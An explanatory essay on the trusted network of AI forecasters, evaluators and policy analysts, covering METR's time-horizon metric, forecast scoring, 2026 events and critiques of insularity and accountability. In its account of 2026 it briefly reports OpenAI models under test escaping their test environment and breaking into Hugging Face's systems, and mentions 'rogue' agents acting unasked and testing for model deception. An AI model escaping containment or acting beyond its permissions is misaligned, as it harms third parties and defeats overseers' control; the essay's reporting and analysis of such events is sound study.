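# Trusted networks of forecasters and analysts in AI governance during fast change

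## What a trusted network of forecasters and analysts is

On 30 September 2026 a United States Senate subcommittee held a hearing on "rogue" AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves and sometimes do things nobody asked them to do. Five witnesses spoke (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). One was a law professor and another was an executive at an industrial cybersecurity firm. The other three run research organisations that are only a few years old. Chris Painter is president of METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which measures what AI systems can do. Marius Hobbhahn is chief executive of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for signs that they knowingly deceive people. Daniel Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit that forecasts how AI will develop. He told the senators that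 forecasting AI had been part of his job at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and that he left partly because he had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly (Kokotajlo, 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*).

These three belong to a fairly small set of people who forecast AI progress, measure it, explain it and advise on it, many of whom know one another. They form a trusted network, which is a group of people in different organisations who act on one another's judgement without checking every claim, based on past record and personal acquaintance. Newspaper readers also rely on claims they haven't checked, but members of a trusted network rely on one another and think they know one another's records at first hand. When AI moves faster than laws and official reviews, governments and AI companies often turn to people like these.

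A November 2026 study illustrates what acting without checking involves. METR's researchers spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic had the right to black out confidential material, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Outside readers therefore could not check the figure and had to take METR's word for it or disregard it. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the report had led many to expect powerful AI sooner.

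### Forecasters, analysts and scores

A forecaster gives probabilities for future events, in a form that anyone can later score. An analyst explains what a development means and what could be done about it, with or without probabilities. One person is often both. Kokotajlo told the Senate that he would guess about a 50% chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028, and then went on to recommend policies. (Automated AI research means AI systems doing the work of building better AI systems.)

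The usual way to score a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. If events of this kind happen 80% of the time, a forecaster who always says 80% will average 0.16, one who always says 99% will average about 0.20, and one who always says 50% will average 0.25. Forecasting contests use scores of this sort because the best policy over many questions is to state the probability one actually believes.

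Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, so about 80% of the things a well-calibrated forecaster calls 80% likely come true. Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. In a town where it rains three days in ten, someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella that day. The Brier score rewards both calibration and the ability to tell wet days from dry ones.

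Kokotajlo's 50% forecast will score 0.25 on this measure whatever happens, so we cannot tell from it alone whether he is a good forecaster. We would need many forecasts, or a more detailed one. The AI Futures Project publishes its team's full probability curves for when AI will fully automate software engineering, and a critic could score those year by year.

A superforecaster is a person with a top record in scored forecasting contests, mostly on geopolitical questions such as elections and wars. The label does not imply any training in AI, and many respected AI forecasters have never earned it.

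Political scientists call a network of experts who advise governments an epistemic community. Peter Haas defined it as a network with a recognised claim to policy-relevant knowledge, whose members share values, beliefs about causes, standards for valid knowledge, and a political aim (Machoň, 2023, *The Influence of Epistemic Communities on International Political Negotiations*). A trusted network requires less agreement, since someone may rely on METR's numbers and reject every policy that METR's staff favour. The AI network seems to meet Haas's definition in part. Most members accept scored forecasts and measured tasks as good evidence, but they agree much less about what is going to happen or what to do about it.

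### The time horizon

Nearly everything these forecasters and analysts write mentions METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human time, that an AI completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, and timed skilled people on most of them. They then ran AI models on the same tasks and modeled the chance of success as σ(β(log h − log t)). Here t is the human time for a task, h is the time horizon, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is an S-shaped function that equals one half at zero, so the chance of success is 50% when t equals h. The time horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in early 2025, doubling roughly every seven months.

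The time horizon covers mainly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and it does not measure how long an AI can work unattended. A model with a two-hour horizon also does not have even odds on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. By May 2026 the best models were too capable for the test, and METR warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable. Its staff added far longer tasks in November, along with some that call for judgement. One of the judgement tasks was to design new tests of AI, and METR's employees found none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's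 *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The time horizon also shows how groups in the network use each other's work. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, takes its figures directly from METR's analysis, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. The AI Futures Project has called METR's test the best one available for extrapolating to very capable AI. A METR researcher has also published a simplified version of the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). A flaw in METR's choice of tasks would therefore affect the work of all three groups.

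The same person can take part in both sides of this exchange. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted the longest time horizon that METR would have measured by the end of the year. Her median forecast was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of a result below about 15 hours and a 20% chance of one above about 40. By March she was working at METR, which had already estimated a new Claude model's time horizon at about 12 hours, with an error range of 5 to 66. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that her forecasts for software engineering already looked much too conservative.

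### Who is in the network

The forecasting groups work in quite different ways. The AI Futures Project writes detailed scenarios, of which *AI 2027* is the best known, and backs them with quantitative models. Samotsvety is a small team of forecasters with strong contest records who publish joint estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute runs studies that put the same questions to superforecasters and subject experts, to compare the two groups once the answers are known. Metaculus is a public website where anyone can enter a probability. It combines the entries and scores them. Sentinel's forecasters review the week's news for early signs of catastrophe and assign probabilities to what they find.

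METR and Epoch AI are the main organisations that measure AI progress. METR had about 30 staff in April 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*. Private philanthropy provides most of its funding, and AI companies give it free use of their models but no cash. Epoch AI tracks computing power, data centres and test scores, and its staff have begun testing models on their own office work. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

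Policy analysts turn forecasts and measurements into advice. Some work at think tanks such as the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and others, such as Mowshowitz, write independently. He blogs as thezvi, and in *AI #196* (November 2026) he gave thanks that readers trusted him to select the news for them, that many listened to his advice in public and in private, and that he had come to direct large sums to causes he believes in. His considerable influence rests almost entirely on his reputation.

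Governments have their own testers, including the UK AI Security Institute and a team inside the US Commerce Department. These officials work closely with the private groups. METR collaborates with the British institute and gives technical support to the European Union's AI Office, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR now runs its time-horizon tests on Inspect, software that the British institute wrote.

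Of the network's members, staff at AI companies know the most, because they work with models the public has not seen, but they are the least free to share what they know. Some of it is published officially. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that its agents' unaided success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Staff also share some of it in a personal capacity. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, wrote on social media that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%, according to The Business Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*.

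People move between these jobs, which is largely how they know each other. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. The AI Futures Project's staff page lists a former OpenAI governance researcher (Kokotajlo), the founder of an advocacy organisation, two former fellows of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and the forecaster who ranks second on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard. Some also work near each other. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's office in Berkeley, California, was one floor above METR's.

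The network has no membership list, and its boundary is unclear. For example, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that METR's chart and the AI Futures Project's forecasts greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can handle. He also calls the people at METR and the AI Futures Project smart and honest and says he has learned from them. Whether he is a member or a friendly critic depends on how many of them would act on his word. Witkin, who wrote *Against the METR graph*, is further from the network. He doubts that the chart measures anything of substance and takes its popularity as a sign of how easily experts accept flawed work that suits a story they already believe.

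People at the core of the network also disagree. When a reporter asked METR's researchers in April 2026 how likely it was that an "intelligence explosion", a runaway process of AI improving AI, would begin that year, their answers ranged from under 1% to around 10%. Ryan Greenblatt, a prominent AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up AI research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's team had not expected much acceleration either, but the team then studied Anthropic and estimated close to a doubling. Mowshowitz wrote that he was surprised only by how many others were surprised. These people trust one another to be honest and careful, but they can evidently still think a colleague's number is badly wrong.

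### The events of 2026

Much of the evidence about such networks comes from a single crowded year.

- Spring: Anthropic unveils Claude Mythos, a model with exceptional skill at finding and exploiting security holes in software.
- July: OpenAI models under test leave their test environment and break into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.
- July: Employees of AI companies sign a joint letter about AI development.
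- September: The researcher Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic and warns in public about the AI race.
- 30 September: Painter, Hobbhahn and Kokotajlo testify at the Senate hearing on rogue AI.
- 3 November: The United States holds its midterm elections.
- 30 November: Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announces a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model.

People who watched the same events hold three views of what the networks contributed. Some think governments and companies cannot respond in time without them, because sound judgement about a new AI system takes years of preparation and a decision may be due in days. Others object that the networks are insular and unaccountable, made up of friends who share funders and assumptions and whom voters did not choose and cannot dismiss. A third group thinks both sides exaggerate the networks' influence, because events, voters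 and officials matter more, and expert advice is mostly considered only after they have already made action likely.

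## The case for relying on a small trusted group when AI changes fast

The argument for relying on a trusted network has four steps. Official reviews take time, and AI keeps changing while they are under way. The officials who must decide can't check technical claims themselves, so they need to know whom to believe. People who already trust one another can skip much of the checking and agree early on what is happening. Finally, chances to act are short, and people who already have an agreed diagnosis and a proposal are better placed to use them.

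### How far AI moves during a review

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) gave new estimates of how fast METR's time horizon was growing. Kokotajlo's median estimate was a doubling every four months and Lifland's was every 4.5 months, where both had previously estimated 5.5. At Kokotajlo's rate, by the end of a six-month review of the best current model, its successors can handle tasks about 2.8 times as long (2^(6/4)). By the end of a twelve-month review, they can handle tasks 8 times as long (2^(12/4)). If a panel spent a year reviewing a leading model with a two-hour horizon, the newest models would have a 16-hour horizon by the time it published its findings.

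| Doubling time | Growth in six months | Growth in twelve months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months (Kokotajlo, April 2026) | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 4.5 months (Lifland, April 2026) | 2.5 times | 6.3 times |
| 5.5 months (both, previous estimate) | 2.1 times | 4.5 times |
| 7 months (METR's original trend, 2019 to 2025) | 1.8 times | 3.3 times |

Even at the slowest of these rates, a review that takes a year describes models well behind the newest ones. A finding that a company guards its models badly probably still holds a year later, but a finding that a model can't carry out a cyberattack by itself may not hold for the next model.

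Trusted networks need time as well. METR's study of Anthropic took eleven weeks, and at Kokotajlo's rate the time horizon would grow by about half over those weeks. Forecasts also go out of date. In the three months before the April update, Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. But a small group can publish a revision in an afternoon, while the European Union took years to negotiate its AI Act.

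### Knowing whom to believe

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a study for the London policy institute Chatham House, found that regulators mostly lack the computing power to test frontier models. They depend on what developers report or voluntarily let them see. In 2023 the British government committed £100 million over two years to its AI institute. Wilkinson and colleagues estimate that a major AI company spends more than that in a week. Officials can hire an expert to assess the companies' claims, but they still have to decide whether to trust that expert's judgment.

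Haas (1992) built his theory of epistemic communities around this difficulty. *Introduction*, his opening essay for a journal issue on expert networks, argued that leaders facing a new and complex problem often don't know what their interests are, let alone how to pursue them. They turn to specialists, frequently only after a crisis has disrupted their habits. The specialists explain causes and likely consequences, point out links to other problems, help a government work out what it wants, and help write the policy. Sometimes they create the shock themselves by publishing a finding. METR may have done this in a small way in November with its estimate of Anthropic's acceleration.

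The theory makes a better case for analysts than for forecasters. Haas wrote that leaders in such cases need an account of how a process works and what would follow from acting on it, rather than guesses about how probable particular events are. On this view, a senator would learn less from Kokotajlo's 50% than from an explanation of how AI could automate AI research and which laws might affect it. Haas also warned that experts can agree and still be wrong. His theory concerns who gets listened to, so it doesn't establish whether AI forecasts deserve attention.

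A network can help an official choose whom to listen to, because its members have already judged one another's work. Members use METR's numbers and would lose a lot if those numbers were bad. Haas observed that when experts split into camps, politicians tend to settle the issue on political grounds. This is less likely when a group broadly agrees, though an official still has to decide whether its members agree because of the evidence or because they are friends.

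### What trust saves

If a tester sees a new model do something alarming in two runs out of twenty, convincing a stranger might take weeks, because she would have to repeat the test, rule out faults in her software and write up the results. A colleague elsewhere who knows how often her early results hold up can start work on the problem the same day. She is also more willing to send unfinished evidence to someone she expects to treat it fairly than to publish it for journalists and competitors to use as they like.

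The April forecasts drew partly on information of this kind. Kokotajlo and colleagues said they expected automation sooner partly because some AI company researchers they respected kept predicting it, in public and in private. They gave these predictions little weight because many other researchers expected it to take longer. But an official review would struggle to use private remarks at all.

*Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) gives a reason to think that small, trusted groups can reach agreement quickly. Cross proposed that an expert network's influence depends heavily on its internal cohesion, which members build through competitive selection and training, frequent meetings, shared professional norms and a common culture. Informal meetings in small groups help the most. People who share norms about how to argue find it easier to reach a common position,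 even if they start far apart.

Cross's examples come from the European Union. She reports that when a government gives its senior military representative instructions that would break an existing consensus, the officer often stays away from the meeting and sends a deputy to read them out. Such strong cohesion surely speeds up agreement, but a defence minister might doubt whether the officer is still representing the government. The members of a group that settles early on one reading of the evidence may also all be wrong together, and that risk needs separate examination.

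### Policy windows

A policy window is a short period in which an issue has attention and a decision becomes possible. John Kingdon, the political scientist who introduced the idea, noticed that problems, proposed solutions and political moods mostly develop separately. Large changes tend to happen when someone brings all three together while the window is open. Many windows open after a sudden, rare and harmful event, such as an oil spill, which the political scientist Thomas Birkland called a focusing event. In his study of space debris, Machoň adds that experts are more likely to keep an issue on the agenda if they can use such an event to present it. They then have to work quickly, because attention fades and opponents regroup.

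Governments can act more easily when experts have already agreed on a diagnosis. Nineteenth-century scientists disagreed for decades about whether a microbe or foul vapours caused cholera. Once they reached a consensus in the late 1890s, according to Cross, governments were able to adopt international sanitary guidelines for the first time. Having a draft agreement ready also helps. Wilkinson and colleagues give the example of the Kigali Amendment of 2016, an international agreement to phase down a family of refrigerant gases. American officials had led the drafting of an amendment years before enough governments were willing to sign one, so negotiators could move fairly quickly when the politics changed.

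The events of 2026 partly fit this pattern. The Senate hearing on rogue AI came within three months of the break-in at Hugging Face. Nobody could have founded a testing organisation, earned a reputation and received an invitation in that time, but METR and Apollo Research already had staff and a track record. However, a hearing is only a chance to persuade senators, and they had not yet decided anything.

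### When expert networks succeed

Scholars have tried to work out when expert networks persuade governments, and Cross condensed their findings into a table of conditions. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, reduced the table to five factors and applied them to AI experts:

- The issue is uncertain and politically prominent.
- The experts have access to the people who decide, and understand them.
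- The field has respected numbers, the problem is at least partly technical, and the experts' aims fit those of existing institutions.
- The experts step in early, or while the questions are still technical.
- They are credible, and more united than their rivals.

Belfield concluded that all five broadly held. He pointed to a 2015 open letter calling for safe and beneficial AI, which more than 8,000 people signed and which helped shape later debate. He expected the experts' influence to shrink but not disappear over the following years, as the issue became less new and more political.

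But Belfield was writing about a much larger group than the forecasters and analysts of 2026. His AI community included researchers, engineers, students and campaigners, and he also attributed their success to the fact that companies could not easily replace them. In 2018, after 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a military AI contract, Google announced that it would not renew it. Google had reason to fear that some of them would leave. A forecaster at a nonprofit can't make that threat, so at least part of the success Belfield described may not carry over.

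Of the five factors, uncertainty has clearly grown by 2026, since even METR's researchers disagree widely about how soon an intelligence explosion might begin. Prominence has grown too. In March of that year, Wilkinson and colleagues still called AI a peripheral concern for decision makers, though they expected this to change within two years. Six months later, senators were questioning witnesses about rogue AI agents.

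Access is good, both in the Senate and at Anthropic, but it depends on permission. A network that relies on a company's goodwill may lose some access just when its findings become inconvenient to the company.

The evidence is more mixed on numbers and institutional fit. METR's time horizon is the kind of respected figure that helps experts persuade others, but by May the best models had exceeded what the test could measure. The network's aims also fit poorly with those of the American government, which in March, according to Wilkinson and colleagues, preferred to shield the industry from regulation. The evidence on timing is mixed too. Belfield thought new capabilities might keep raising technical questions, and models such as Claude Mythos have done so. But 2026 also brought a national election and public letters from AI companies' employees, and experts have less of an advantage once an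 issue reaches voters.

Unity is the weakest of the five. Kokotajlo and Lifland work at the same small organisation and forecast with the same model, but in April their median dates for an automated coder were two years apart, in mid-2028 and mid-2030. Members of the wider network disagree more, particularly about what governments should do.

No one knows how much each factor matters. Most of the research consists of single case studies, and scholars can more easily find networks that succeeded than ones nobody noticed. Cross doubts one factor, uncertainty. She thinks it gives experts room to work, but that more of it doesn't necessarily make them more successful. She also thinks experts may need to establish themselves before a crisis to have a legitimate voice when one comes. This seems to me the most useful point for AI, and METR's seat at the Senate hearing is consistent with it.

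### The arms controllers and the missile treaty

The best-known success of an American expert network on a dangerous technology is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against each other's nuclear missiles. *The emergence of cooperation* (1992), by the political scientist Emanuel Adler, traces the treaty to a community of scientists and strategists. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *linkpost the emergence of cooperation*, recommends Adler's article and describes the arms controllers as similar in many ways to the effective altruism movement, which has many members in AI safety.

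The community had two main sources. Many of its physicists had worked in wartime laboratories, including those that built the atomic bomb. Its economists and mathematicians gathered around RAND, a research organisation that worked for the Air Force. There, Albert Wohlstetter studied how easily a surprise attack could destroy American bombers and missiles. The economist Thomas Schelling worked out how two enemies could both gain from arrangements that made war less likely. Jerome Wiesner, an engineer, directed the staff of the Gaither study, a 1957 government review of how the country could survive a nuclear attack. The work convinced him that no defence could prevent an enormous loss of life if the Soviet Union kept matching American efforts.

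These people concluded that missile defences could make both countries less safe. If one country can shield its cities, the other will build more missiles to get through. In a crisis, the shielded country might also be tempted to strike first and rely on its defences to stop the enemy's remaining missiles. Most senior officers found such theories odd.

The idea reached the American government through official appointments. Wiesner joined the President's Science Advisory Committee, whose first 18 members also included the physicists Hans Bethe and Isidor Rabi, and later became President Kennedy's science adviser. The idea reached the Soviet side more slowly. At East–West talks in 1958, Western experts often said they expected to convince their counterparts by logical argument. Scientists from both sides also met privately at the Pugwash conferences on nuclear weapons. In 1967 the American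 defence secretary, Robert McNamara, put the case against missile defence to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, who rejected it. Five years later the two governments signed a treaty that allowed each country only two defended sites. Adler concluded that American experts developed the idea, their government chose it as its basis for negotiation, and it then spread to the Soviet Union.

Scholars disagree about how much credit the experts deserve. Those who emphasise the balance of power can point out that, by 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other and neither wanted to pay for a race in missile defence, so they might have reached a deal without the experts. It is also hard to establish whether Soviet leaders learned the argument from Americans or worked it out for themselves. Public protest played a part too, since many Americans objected to missile defences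 in the late 1960s. Ronald Krebs, a critic whom Cross answers, thinks experts often prevail on technical details but seldom on the basic questions of foreign policy.

Even if we accept Adler's account, it supports only part of the argument for trusted networks. The experts had a diagnosis and a proposal ready when the politics became favourable, but fifteen years passed between the Gaither study and the treaty, so we can learn little about speed from this case. Adler described the arms controllers as several factions that shared common ground against their rivals. This suggests that a network can succeed with less cohesion than Cross's hypothesis implies, which is somewhat encouraging for a divided AI network.

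### Three crises

Wilkinson and colleagues looked for lessons in faster-moving events. They compared the responses to the 2007–08 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry cyberattack and the COVID-19 pandemic, using published research and interviews with crisis experts.

In the financial crisis, central banks and finance ministries already had staff, legal powers and a good understanding of how trouble spreads between banks. They organised emergency loans, guarantees and bailouts. Tighter international rules for banks followed. Poorer countries suffered from the crisis but had little say in the new rules.

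WannaCry, malicious software that locked people's files and demanded a ransom, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It struck over a third of the trusts that run services in Britain's National Health Service. Private security firms and Britain's new National Cyber Security Centre led the first response, sharing information through informal contacts. By the evening an independent researcher had stopped the spread by registering a domain name. Wilkinson and colleagues think this informality made the response more agile and was possible because the problem was narrow and technical. Britain later centralised its response to cyber crises, but the attack led to little new international governance.

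The pandemic went much worse. Governments set their own policies, from Sweden's largely voluntary measures to China's strict lockdowns, and the World Health Organization had no power to make them cooperate. Expert advice became a political issue, and countries blamed one another.

Wilkinson and colleagues concluded from these cases that governments respond to crises best when they can use existing expertise, institutions and monitoring systems. That is plausible, but three cases are too few to isolate the effect of preparation. The financial crisis hurt all the major economies at once, which also gave them a common reason to act. The world had plenty of epidemiologists and the World Health Organization before COVID-19, so having experts in place evidently isn't enough if governments don't trust them or if nobody has the authority to act on their advice.

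### Whether the group has to be small and informal

Most of this evidence favours preparation, and officials did much of it. Central bankers had legal powers, and government negotiators drafted the refrigerant agreement. Cross notes that the American government first selected the arms controllers. Machoň found that independent scientific associations helped put space debris on the United Nations' agenda, but that experts from a committee of government space agencies influenced the guidelines the UN eventually adopted.

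Nobody can know the past record of thousands of people at first hand, so the kind of trust that lets someone act on a colleague's unfinished result probably works only in fairly small groups. Such groups can exist inside official bodies. Cross points out that many expert networks sit within governments, where they often have better access to decision-makers. Wilkinson and colleagues want experts to have personal contacts with each other and government AI institutes to have formal duties in a crisis. It is unclear whether such institutes could do the job well. In March 2026, the same researchers saw no international institution that looked well suited to handling an AI crisis. Until one exists, governments may have little choice but to call the people they know.

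WannaCry also shows that informal contacts can miss organizations that need advice. While security experts were exchanging information, central advice did not reach some hospital trusts early enough, so they shut down their systems as a precaution even though the software had not yet locked them. The experts' personal contacts helped them respond quickly, but the hospitals needed an official body with a duty to call them.

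## The case that close-knit groups are insular and unaccountable

Critics dislike the closeness that lets members of a network act quickly on one another's word. They argue that these people mostly listen to each other, that nobody can hold them to account, and that some of them stand to gain from their own advice. The critics include sociologists, a left-wing magazine, an adviser to President Trump and some people who work in AI safety, and they agree on little else. Most of them write about the whole AI safety community, which has thousands of members, so their evidence applies only loosely to the smaller set of forecasters and analysts.

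### Insularity

The most detailed study of the community's habits is *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, which Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska and three colleagues published in 2024. It is an ethnography, a study based on observing a group and talking to its members. Ahmed described the work in *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink. The team began in 2022 by looking at the FTX Future Fund, the grant-making arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, and at 80,000 Hours, a careers site for effective altruism, a movement that tries to use money and careers to do as much good as possible. They also interviewed people who work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act on human values, and asked them what they did every day and how they knew they were making progress.

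Ahmed and colleagues concluded that effective altruists, people who study extinction risks and AI safety researchers had merged into one epistemic community. They described four channels that sustain it and reinforce one another: online community-building (web forums and career advice), AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. The paper opens with the example of a student who reads the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* with a campus group, finds the forums, takes a job building language models and reads safety papers from the forums in her spare time. People who followed this path now work in companies, universities and policy organisations. An official who consults a company scientist, a professor and a think-tank analyst could therefore mistake their views for three independent opinions when all three learned the subject in the same community.

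Ahmed and colleagues treat forecasting as one of four practices that hold a community together and spread its ideas. This is a little awkward for the network, whose members treat forecasts as evidence. Forecasting can serve both purposes. A scored forecast is right or wrong regardless of who made it, but a group of friends who choose the questions may never ask the ones that would embarrass them.

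On the podcast, Ahmed complained that members post research on forums without peer review and build on it very quickly because they feel such urgency. She also said that leading figures never have to explain what everyone would lose if they were wrong. One possible loss is attention to problems AI already causes, such as biased hiring software and wrongful arrests based on face recognition, because politicians have limited time. In 2024 she could still describe the community's fears as speculative. The break-in at Hugging Face has made that harder to say, but a group can be right about a danger and still be insular.

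Some people much closer to the field have similar worries. *The perils of AI safety's insularity* appeared in Transformer, a news site funded mainly by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which also funds much AI safety work. According to the essay, METR started inside the Alignment Research Center, which the former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano founded. By the time of the essay, Christiano had become head of safety at the American government's AI testing centre, and he is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. Transformer's sources generally thought people handled such ties in good faith, but Transformer objected that the ties at least look like conflicts of interest, and that people who share offices, homes and funders can mistake groupthink for truth.

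The same essay gives examples of how the community keeps strangers out. To join the AI Alignment Forum, a selective discussion site, a researcher must first earn "significant trust" from existing members, and a professional job in alignment isn't enough. In 2023 the AI professor David Krueger listed the reasons safety researchers gave him for not publishing in ordinary academic venues, including "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." This insularity hurts insiders too. Academics who study language software told Transformer that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which examines the inner workings of AI models, often reinvent existing methods.

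The usual defence of close-knit groups is that they are faster. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. That is an exaggeration, but AI does change a good deal in three months. Alex Altair, who was hiring for a small research team, said he must vet a stranger from scratch but can just message someone he knows. Working through a network does save time, but it also means that a capable stranger has to be considerably better than a friend to get the same hearing.

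Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tried to measure the separation between AI safety researchers and AI ethics researchers, who study harms such as bias and unfairness in systems already in use. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on either subject from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with more than one paper.

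Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp, either safety or ethics. The figure would be about 50% if the two camps were equal in size and researchers chose co-authors at random. They also found that 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety and one ethics researcher were connected through at most five co-author links, compared with the 21.5% expected if the safety and ethics labels were assigned at random.

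The study supports the charge of insularity less than its headline number suggests. Ethics researchers collaborate within their own camp almost as much as safety researchers do (68.2% of their collaborations, against 73.5%), so the study shows two camps avoiding each other. About half of the 4,564 authors had used at least one keyword from each list. Roytburg and Miller also stress that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest routes between the camps, but the figure is still 53% when they shuffle the safety and ethics labels, so most of that concentration comes from a few people having many co-authors. The study covers only conference papers, so analysts who publish on blogs or their own organisations' websites hardly appear.

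Members of the network reply that they disagree constantly and in public, as Kokotajlo and Lifland do about the automated coder. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on 17 interviews with AI safety experts, found more opposition to the field's standard views than its author had expected, and a field more divided than an outsider might guess. This is good evidence against the idea that everyone says the same thing. It is weaker evidence against Ahmed's complaint, because people who argue about when AI will automate research have already agreed on which question to argue about.

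### Accountability

Kokotajlo and METR's staff are unelected, as are most experts who advise governments, but many of those experts hold an official post. Jerome Wiesner, who argued against missile defence inside the White House, was appointed by a president who had to face voters. An independent forecaster who advises badly can lose her reputation, but only if people find out what she advised.

Testimony to the Senate is public, so anyone who thinks Kokotajlo's 50% is wrong can publish a rebuttal. Private advice is harder to correct. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Zvi Mowshowitz relayed what Nate Soares, a leading advocate of stopping AI development, said about a September meeting in Washington. Soares had arranged to see one representative, but about six came through the room, asking how much time they had and what they should do. Conversations like this normally leave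 no transcript, so if Soares told them something that most forecasters would dispute, those forecasters had no way to know.

Critics also argue that the way this work is funded weakens accountability. According to Transformer, Coefficient Giving alone has put more than $205 million into AI risk work since January 2024. A nonprofit that gives bad advice can carry on if its donor is satisfied, whereas a business might lose customers. *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector*, a scholarly chapter on this kind of giving, notes that donors get little useful feedback about what works because some of the feared harms may appear only in the future.

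Much more money may be coming. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reported that Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. At the company's February valuation of $380 billion, Transformer put the pledges at about $37.8 billion, nearly ten times what Coefficient Giving has ever granted. At the $965 billion valuation from Anthropic's May fundraising, the pledges would be worth roughly $97 billion if the founders' stakes had not shrunk. Donors and recipients also have unusually close ties. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic. He was once Dario Amodei's roommate and is now married to Amodei's sister Daniela, the company's president, according to The Standard's *Effective Altruism*.

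Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, worries about where such money will go. In *The Flood*, published in July 2026, he argued that AI safety in Washington consists of a handful of advocacy organisations with one narrow strand of tactical thinking. His main example is the Great American AI Act, a draft of nearly 300 pages by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte. It would have turned the strictest state rules on frontier AI into federal law and given more money to the government's AI testing centre. In return, industry would have got pre-emption, meaning the federal law would override many state laws on AI development.

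Someone who cares mainly about catastrophic risk could reasonably have accepted or rejected that bargain. But the prominent safety groups rejected it, and Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements against Trahan that attacked pre-emption and ignored the safety provisions. Leicht attributes this to the groups' choices to wait for a better deal and to build a broad alliance with unions, child-safety campaigners and populists who would never have accepted this one. He thinks both choices were defensible, but he worries that a politician who wants to try a different bargain will now expect an attack from the people who should have been interested, and that new donors will find nobody else to fund.

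Leicht admits that he liked the draft and that it probably would not have passed anyway. He doesn't blame the groups, since any organisation has to bet on some strategy, and he wants donors to fund more organisations with different strategies. His argument concerns campaigners more than forecasters, but it is probably the most useful version of the accountability charge, because he identifies a decision that a few people made, the alternative they rejected and who might be harmed as a result.

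Defenders can correctly answer that industry lobbies are also small and private. The donors to Leading the Future, a network of political committees that opposes strict AI laws, include Greg Brockman of OpenAI and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem*. By February the network had spent more than $1 million against one congressional candidate, Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI safety law.

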